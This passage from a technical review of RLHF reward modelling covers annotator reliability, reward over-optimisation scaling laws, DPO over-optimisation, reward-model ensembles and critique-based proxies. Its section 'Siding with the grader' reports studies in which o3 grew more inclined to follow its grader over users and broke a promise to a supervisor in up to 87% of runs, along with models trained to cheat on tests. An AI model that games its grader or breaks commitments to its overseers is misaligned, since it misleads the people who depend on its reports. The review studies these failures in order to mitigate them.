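3. The method compares each annotator's labels with the current scores. Trust rises if the labels mostly match, moves towards zero if they are unrelated, and turns negative if they mostly contradict the scores.
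4. The scores change again, now with more weight on labels from annotators whose trust is far from zero. Labels from annotators with negative trust count in reverse.
5. Scores and trust continue to adjust together. Dividing by the largest trust value keeps them all between −1 and 1.

In simulations with three reliable annotators and a fourth who reversed every preference, Hosseini and colleagues' method recovered the right reward in all 200 runs. The average trust was about 0.84 for the reliable annotators and −0.84 for the fourth. When the scores started at large random values instead of blank, only 36% of runs succeeded, because the method assigned high trust to whichever annotators happened to agree with the random scores.

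The policies improved too. On the puck task, with one reversed annotator in four, TriTrust reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels one at a time, reached about half of TriTrust's rate. A consistently reversed annotator was more useful than a random one, because flipping the labels back recovers the information. In a walking task with 500 comparisons and two reliable annotators out of five, replacing one of the three random annotators with a reversed one raised the final score from 263 to 533.

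TriTrust fails when most of the informative annotators are reversed. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it found the right reward in none of the 200 runs. This happens because changing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same. The labels therefore can't determine which version is right, and the method follows the majority. Across every possible mix of ten annotators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Extra labels made up for random annotators in the walking task, but not for a reversed majority.

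These annotators were all simulated. Real annotators seldom reverse every label and are more likely to make the same mistake as each other. Suppose five annotators forget the leap-year exception for century years and a sixth remembers it. On a broad set of questions, the sixth mostly agrees with the others and keeps a high trust value, but is still outvoted on years like 1900. If all the questions were about such years, the sixth would disagree with the others every time, so TriTrust would assign negative trust and reverse the sixth's correct labels.

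A single trust value also can't describe someone who is reliable when judging one quality but unusual when judging another, like the psychiatrist who wanted every reply to include an explicit AI disclaimer. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the method is suitable only when annotators share one objective. When people hold different values, it could reverse a legitimate minority view.

Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability, infer the most likely true label, and give more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. They report better results than common RLHF methods. But when Metcalf and colleagues trained only on pairs with high agreement, the policy's performance did not meaningfully improve.

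Pan and colleagues developed a filter that works without information about who gave each label. It identifies labels that contradict those of similar responses and drops about as many as are estimated to be wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF with 20% of the labels flipped, the average error in the predicted label was 0.07 with the filter, compared with 0.27 with ordinary training. Much of that improvement comes from undoing the shrinkage, since a model that fits the flipped labels perfectly would predict 80% where the true answer is 100%, an error of 0.2.

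The gains for the trained policy were smaller. A language model trained against the filtered reward model responded safely to 74.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, compared with 72.7% after ordinary training. On two other benchmarks the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 percentage points. Pan and colleagues didn't train a policy on the unflipped labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage the filter repaired. They acknowledge that the filter may fail when wrong labels are as consistent as right ones, as they are when the error is tied to length.

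### Known answers and large-scale curation

Developers can check consensus against questions they already know the answers to, often called golden questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these should have clear answers and look like ordinary items, so that annotators can't tell when someone is checking them. They used a reward model to find pairs with an obvious winner. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than the attention checks common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option".

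A handful of golden questions won't reliably catch a careless annotator. Someone who answers a third of items at random gets about one in six wrong, and still has a 40% chance of answering five golden questions without a mistake. With 20 questions, the chance falls to about 3%. Even a long test mainly catches carelessness, because golden questions are pairs with an obvious winner, where a shared misconception is least likely to show.

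*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines human checking with automatic filtering on a much larger scale. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of pairs using web searches, AI models and code execution. Language models then labelled further pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for checked pairs that the current reward model got wrong and collected more pairs like them. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

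The resulting reward models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so their performance is good evidence for the value of better data. The 8-billion-parameter version, built on the open language model Qwen3, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. The new model also scored higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a reward model (82.6 against 75.4). But filtering by agreement with an existing reward model keeps pairs whose labels match that model's mistakes, so any error that the human checkers missed in the first stage could spread through the second.

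### Why accuracy on held-out labels is a weak guide

Developers usually choose between reward models by testing them on labels held out from training. Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the score on RewardBench, the standard test, from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks. They also cite several studies in which RewardBench scores correlated weakly or even inversely with the quality of the policies trained with those reward models.

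Random flips in the held-out labels compress differences in measured accuracy, just as they compress preferences. With 16% of labels flipped, a perfect reward model scores 84% and one that is right on 90% of pairs scores 77%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to about seven. Systematic errors are worse, because a reward model that shares them scores higher. If annotators favour long answers, a reward model that also favours them can score higher than one that ranks answers perfectly by quality.

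Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. A reward model that scores the worse of two similar answers slightly higher loses as much accuracy as one that gives a dangerous answer an enormous score. But the policy's shift depends on the size of the gap between scores, so it would barely move towards the slightly overrated answer and would strongly favour the dangerous one.

The largest problem with test accuracy is that it averages over ordinary outputs, while training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly, except that one in 200 is nonsense that it scores above everything else. Only about 1% of random pairs contain the nonsense, so the model's accuracy is about 99%, but a policy trained hard enough against it will produce only nonsense. Another reward model might misrank answers of nearly equal quality and be only 85% accurate,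 yet still lead the policy to good answers.

Metcalf and colleagues similarly found that, until the last round of feedback, policies trained on human labels performed almost identically to those trained on computed labels, even on the tasks where the two sets of labels agreed less.

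## How optimising a learned reward lowers true quality

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n outputs for a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself to raise the score. With either method, true quality often rises at first and then falls while the score keeps climbing.

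### How selection favours errors

Suppose a reward model's score is an output's true quality plus an error. For 999 outputs in every 1,000, the quality is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and so is the error, independently. The remaining output is a long apology that never answers the question. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model gives it a 3. Over all outputs the errors almost cancel out. Over the outputs that best-of-n picks, they don't:

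| Outputs sampled | Average score of the chosen output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | −1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

With ten samples, the winner is usually good but overrated, because an ordinary output scores 2 only if it is good and the error is in its favour. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is an apology, which then outscores every real answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

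Whether optimisation lowers true quality depends on which outputs the reward model's errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n loses nothing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four patterns as optimisation gets stronger: true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Most measurements concern the rise followed by a fall.

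### Measuring the curve

Measuring this curve with people would take a great many judgements, because researchers would need new ones at every level of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of human annotators, and treated its score as true quality, or gold reward.

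Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

Gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gain in gold reward closely followed

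$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constant $a$ sets how steeply gold reward climbs early on, and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies that gold reward climbs infinitely steeply.

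For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a formula of its own, with natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ as an illustration. Gold reward is then $d - 0.2d^2$, which peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25 and is back to zero at $d = 5$. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples:

| Samples | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
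|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With ten samples, best-of-n achieves 72% of the largest possible gain in true quality, and it would take about 200 billion samples to lose the whole gain. So best-of-n is fairly tolerant of drawing too many samples, at least on average and with these constants.

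Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

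The standard training objective includes a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. It acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty can stop a policy before its gold reward starts to fall, but can't increase the maximum gold reward it reaches.

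A larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence, although the larger one started out better and gained less.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary random error in the scores makes a policy disappointing but doesn't make it worse. Suppose gold reward $X$ and error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. Gao and colleagues show that an output with score $s$ then has an expected gold reward of

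$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, an output that scores 4 has an average true quality of 2. Half of the apparent gain is error, but an output that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 4. Gold reward fell in the experiments, so some of the errors must be of another kind.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the annotators saw, past the point where extra length helps.

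The size of the rarest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are vanishingly rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are much less rare. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make true quality arbitrarily high.

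When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get very high rewards without being any better than the original policy. Suppose a policy answers one prompt in 100,000 with an output that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average reward rises by 10, although it answers all the other prompts as before. The KL divergence can stay close to zero, because a heavy tail means the original policy already had some real chance of producing such an output.

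Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with the highest possible score. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would raise a policy's average reward by only 0.026, while increasing its KL divergence by 13. Rare, extremely high scores therefore probably don't explain over-optimisation in reward models like these. A more likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of what the policy writes, such as the length of its answers. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice.

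### How much more labels help

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more labels brought higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but without a neat formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move no further than a KL divergence of $K$, the largest attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly like

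$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

They derive this from a simplified model. Every possible output has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given output is a suitable answer to a prompt with probability $p$. The original policy chooses among suitable outputs without any information about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then gain more than

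$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1+2pM)\big)}.$$

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The half about divergence starts from the original policy. Because it chooses blindly, the reward of its choice is just a random draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how much the average can differ under a new policy whose divergence is at most $K$. For every positive number $t$,

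$$t \times \text{gain} \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit, which concerns data, doesn't depend on divergence and comes from counting outputs. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs. The labels contain no information about any other output, so choosing one outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. The best possible result is therefore to find the best suitable output among those compared, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are suitable. The highest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. Counting the option of gaining nothing as one more candidate gives $N = 1 + 2pM$, and substituting this value gives the limit.

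Both limits apply however the developer learns from the labels, even if the labels are noisy. The developer can nearly reach them by comparing every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs and choosing the suitable one that wins most often, which gets within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit when $M$ and $K$ are large. Random labelling errors average out in each output's share of wins.

The formula also indicates that moving the policy further stops helping once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, because the labels then limit quality. Ten times as many labels raise that threshold by 2.3, which in best-of-n means up to ten times as many samples. The formula gives only the height of the peak, and doesn't predict how fast quality falls when a developer optimises past it.

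The theoretical model's biggest simplification is that one output's reward carries no information about another's. Real reward models are useful because they generalise from answers they have seen to new ones, and the theoretical model reduces all of this to the single number $p$. The experiment is therefore better evidence about real reward models than the proof is.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers to real user prompts, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using both best-of-n and reweighting the answers by the exponential of their proxy score, which is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any amount of optimisation.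 In the noisy runs, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so 33.6% differed from the exact labels. Labels were most likely to flip when the two answers had similar gold rewards.

They compared four formulas for how the peak depends on $M$. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that each formula explains, for some of the runs:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
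|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better for the two larger proxies, but in the noisy runs $\log M$ fits about as well, and for the smallest proxy slightly better. Each fit uses only ten reward models, and the two formulas have almost the same shape for $M$ between 600 and 300,000. Aouad and colleagues suspect that results from noisy labels follow the predicted curve closely only when there are more labels.

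Under both formulas, the returns from buying more labels diminish steeply. On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, going from 600 to 4,800 comparisons brings 37% of the total gain between 600 and 300,000, while going from 38,400 to 300,000 brings 30% and takes 62 times as many additional labels. Doubling the 300,000 would add another 9% of that total. To repeat the whole experiment's gain, a developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 150 million if $\log M$ is the right formula. At $1 each, the bottom of Lambert's price range for human labels, even 150 million comparisons would cost $150 million.

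A developer who collects more labels on the same prompts may see even worse returns. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement must come from the wider range of prompts. Reusing old labels also doesn't help as much as collecting new ones. When Gao and colleagues trained reward models for four passes over 2,000 comparisons, the gold reward didn't change, whereas a single pass over 8,000 comparisons raised it substantially.

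Aouad and colleagues haven't tested their formula with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The formula seems to work even when rewards depart somewhat from the normal distribution the theory assumes, since the gold rewards they inspected for four prompts were skewed.

### What a gold model leaves out

In these experiments the gold model is right by definition. The proxies make mistakes only because they are small, have limited data or learn from randomly flipped labels. Human annotators share blind spots, and a curve measured against a gold model can't show the effect of those blind spots. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

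The length example from the previous section shows how large the gap could be. Suppose annotators add half a point for every extra hundred words, regardless of quality, but beyond a certain length each extra hundred words makes an answer 0.2 points worse. Beyond that length, the annotators' rating still rises by 0.3 points per hundred words. A policy that adds 1,000 words beyond it lowers true quality by 2 points and raises the rating by 3. A gold model that had learned perfectly from the annotators would give the same 3-point increase, so an experiment that used it to measure quality would show steady improvement.

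Gold models also have faults. Gao and colleagues report the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, it selected "A sponge", the traditional answer, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would call this last step a decline, but the gold reward rose. Results for a single prompt are far noisier than the averages.

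Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring the missing effect because people judged the outputs. After the model was trained, evaluators on the reading task accepted more of its wrong arguments with 100% confidence, so asking annotators how sure they were might not have exposed the problem. Faults in the training setup make the experiment an unreliable measure of the effect's size, and no one has yet measured an equivalent of Gao's curve with human judges.

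### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the labels themselves, with no separate reward model to exploit, but the same rise and fall in quality appears. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three direct methods, each at seven KL penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 judge how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

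Under weak penalties, most models performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected outputs. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve and a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, both fitted the results well. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. GPT-4 judged the outputs in place of people, so its biases limit these results just as a gold model's would.

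This happens because the training loss depends only on how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred output than that of the rejected one. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the preferred output's falls less. The labels don't determine which other outputs gain the lost probability, and these may include ones that no annotator has seen.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs. One annotator prefers the first output to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the original policy was equally likely to produce the first two, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between them, but also of one that produces each of them 1% of the time and the third output 98% of the time. The labels don't favour either policy, however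 bad the third output is. In a small simulation, all three methods shifted substantial probability to outputs that weren't in the data.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, found much the same with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a gold reward model as the judge. Under a weak penalty, existing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data, and all but one of the earlier remedies they tried still over-optimised. They argue that the penalty built into direct methods is accurate only near the original policy, because training computes it on that policy's outputs. As the new policy moves away, the penalty stops constraining it. Methods that keep sampling from the current policy avoid this problem but need more compute.

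### Siding with the grader

So far, the policy exploits errors without representing them as errors. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models might one day manipulate their reward deliberately, and warned that the curves in their paper might then no longer hold. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for an early form of this in OpenAI's o3. They tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to do whatever it has learned is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training.

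It is hard to tell whether a model serves its grader or its users, because its behaviour is the same either way whenever the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They took versions of o3 from four stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Comparing the two copies' code shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the users'. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

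Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set those three against one another. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

A further test set honesty against success. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task:

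| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished at any cost.

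Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks where cheating on the tests earned reward. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Rewarding the wrong behaviour may therefore strengthen a model's tendency to adopt the grader's preferred style, though the size of the effect differs greatly between models.

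The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the documents described an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on preference labels. A capable policy might plausibly treat both kinds of grader alike, but the experiments didn't test this. If it does, annotators' blind spots become more dangerous, because a policy that has learned what its grader overlooks can deliberately produce outputs that the grader will overrate. In best-of-n, such an output is selected only if the policy happens to write it.

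## How fresh labels, audits and limits reduce over-optimisation

The simplest defence against over-optimisation is to stop training before true quality falls. The proxy reward keeps rising past that point, so a developer needs people to keep judging new outputs to detect the fall. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) collected 100 expert scores after every 50 training steps in some of their runs. They also found that the point at which quality began to fall varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a stopping point from one run may not suit the next.

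### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A KL penalty needs no new labels, and Gao and colleagues found that it acts much like stopping training early. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed a penalty as strong as 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation against a single reward model with the penalty alone, and the policy then improved much less. The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that developers want a policy to move away from its starting point when the improvement is real.

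Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, that the loss from using a flawed reward model grows exponentially as its errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker. This follows from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an output by half a point, that output becomes 1.6 times as likely as it should be, compared with a correctly scored output, at $\beta = 1$, and 148 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

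An ordinary penalty may be enough to prevent a large decline in gold reward. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that in experiments with small language models, gold reward levelled off and ended no more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, even though proxy reward kept rising. But a policy that stays close to its starting point in one stage of training isn't necessarily safer in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset made reasoning models exploit the reward model more when they later trained on their own outputs.

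Neither the penalty nor early stopping corrects a wrong label. The penalty limits the harm from a systematic label error because it limits all change to the model. Early stopping may not limit that harm, because experts who share the annotators' preference for long answers would see steady progress as answers grew too long and would never tell the developer to stop.

### Combining several reward models

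A developer can also train several reward models on the same labels and combine their scores. This costs computing time but no expert labels. Coste and colleagues trained groups of five that differed only in their random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are cautious, because they mark an output down when the models disagree. The example below subtracts half the variance:

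| Output | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.5 from every model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad answer that every model overrates | 4 from every model | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer that only one reward model overrated scores higher than the good answer under the mean, but lower under the two cautious rules. The answer that every model overrated scores highest under all three rules.

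Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels at random and used a gold model as the judge. They saw no over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling with either cautious rule, even at 12,500 samples, and final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Reinforcement learning still needed a KL penalty, but 0.01 was enough.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. Combining reward models helped, and more varied groups helped more, but the models in a group still shared mistakes. The team trained a language model from scratch five times, then made five reward models from each copy. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen output above the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five built on the same copy and 90% with five built on different copies. After reinforcement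 learning against one of these groups, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers.

The two results are compatible because Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their labels contained no human bias that all five models could learn. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs differ greatly from their training data, so agreement between the models is least informative when optimisation is strongest.

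More recent theory shows how the scoring rules relate. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula for the cautious reward, in which the average runs over the reward models' scores:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] \approx \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta}.$$

This approaches the mean score when the KL penalty is very strong and the lowest score when it is very weak. A policy that can move more freely should be scored more cautiously. At $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives the bad answer in the table's second row a score of 2.2, below the good answer's 2.5.

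In practice, caution may matter less than the formula suggests. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) combined five AI judges to choose among 32 answers to each school maths problem. Five judges did slightly better than one, but no other way of combining their scores clearly beat the plain mean. The test had only 120 problems and the model rarely solved them, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit. Sampling 32 answers is also much weaker optimisation than sampling 12,500, with fewer chances of finding an answer that only one judge overrates.

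Shared errors limit how much extra judges can add. If the errors of $J$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In Afrin and Shihab's data, four judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise prove that a large enough group leads to the ideal policy if the models' errors average out to zero, but not if the models share errors. Reward models trained on the same biased labels will share that bias whichever scoring rule the developer uses.

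### Relabelling as the policy changes

When the policy starts producing outputs unlike the labelled ones, reweighting the old labels can help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model while the policy trains, giving more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved summaries and chatbot answers without new labels. However, reweighting can't supply information about a kind of output that no annotator has judged, and it can give a wrong label more weight.

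Fresh labels can reduce over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, a gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and a new reward model learned from the labels. First-round policies ended with negative gold reward if they moved far enough from the original policy, while later policies still had positive gold reward at the same distance. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

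Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Some of that benefit comes from having more labels, but reward models trained only on the newest batch also beat those from the first round, which were trained on the same number of labels, so fresh labels help too. Because a gold model gave the labels, the experiment can't show what happens when each new batch contains the same mistakes as earlier ones. Annotators who prefer long answers would presumably keep preferring them, and each round would teach the reward model to favour even longer ones.

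### Replacing labels with written critiques

Ye and Benton tried to get more from each expert judgement by collecting written feedback. In their first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a critique of each output and scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy judge was built from the same model as the policy, so it was cheaper and weaker than the expert.

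The basic loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy against the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's scores for new outputs start to fall.
3. Collect the expert's critiques of the current outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then resume training.

Ye and Benton compared this with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered, and how many fewer expert judgements it used:

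| Proxy | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, stopped at its peak | 8% | 39% |
| Given new grading instructions | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on smaller batches of critiques | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on larger batches of critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Early stopping alone achieved gains of about 3 points for stories and 7 for research plans (first row). New grading instructions helped with stories, but for research plans they did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. In both tasks, rewriting the instructions again after the first update added little. The fine-tuned proxies remained reliable enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

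These methods take less expert time than direct training, but they still take a lot. For research plans, even the smaller batches required 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. A human expert who took ten minutes per critique would need 500 hours for the first batch. Choosing which outputs to send to the expert didn't reduce this time. When Ye and Benton wrote new grading instructions, critiques of randomly chosen outputs were as useful as critiques of outputs on which the proxy was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert.

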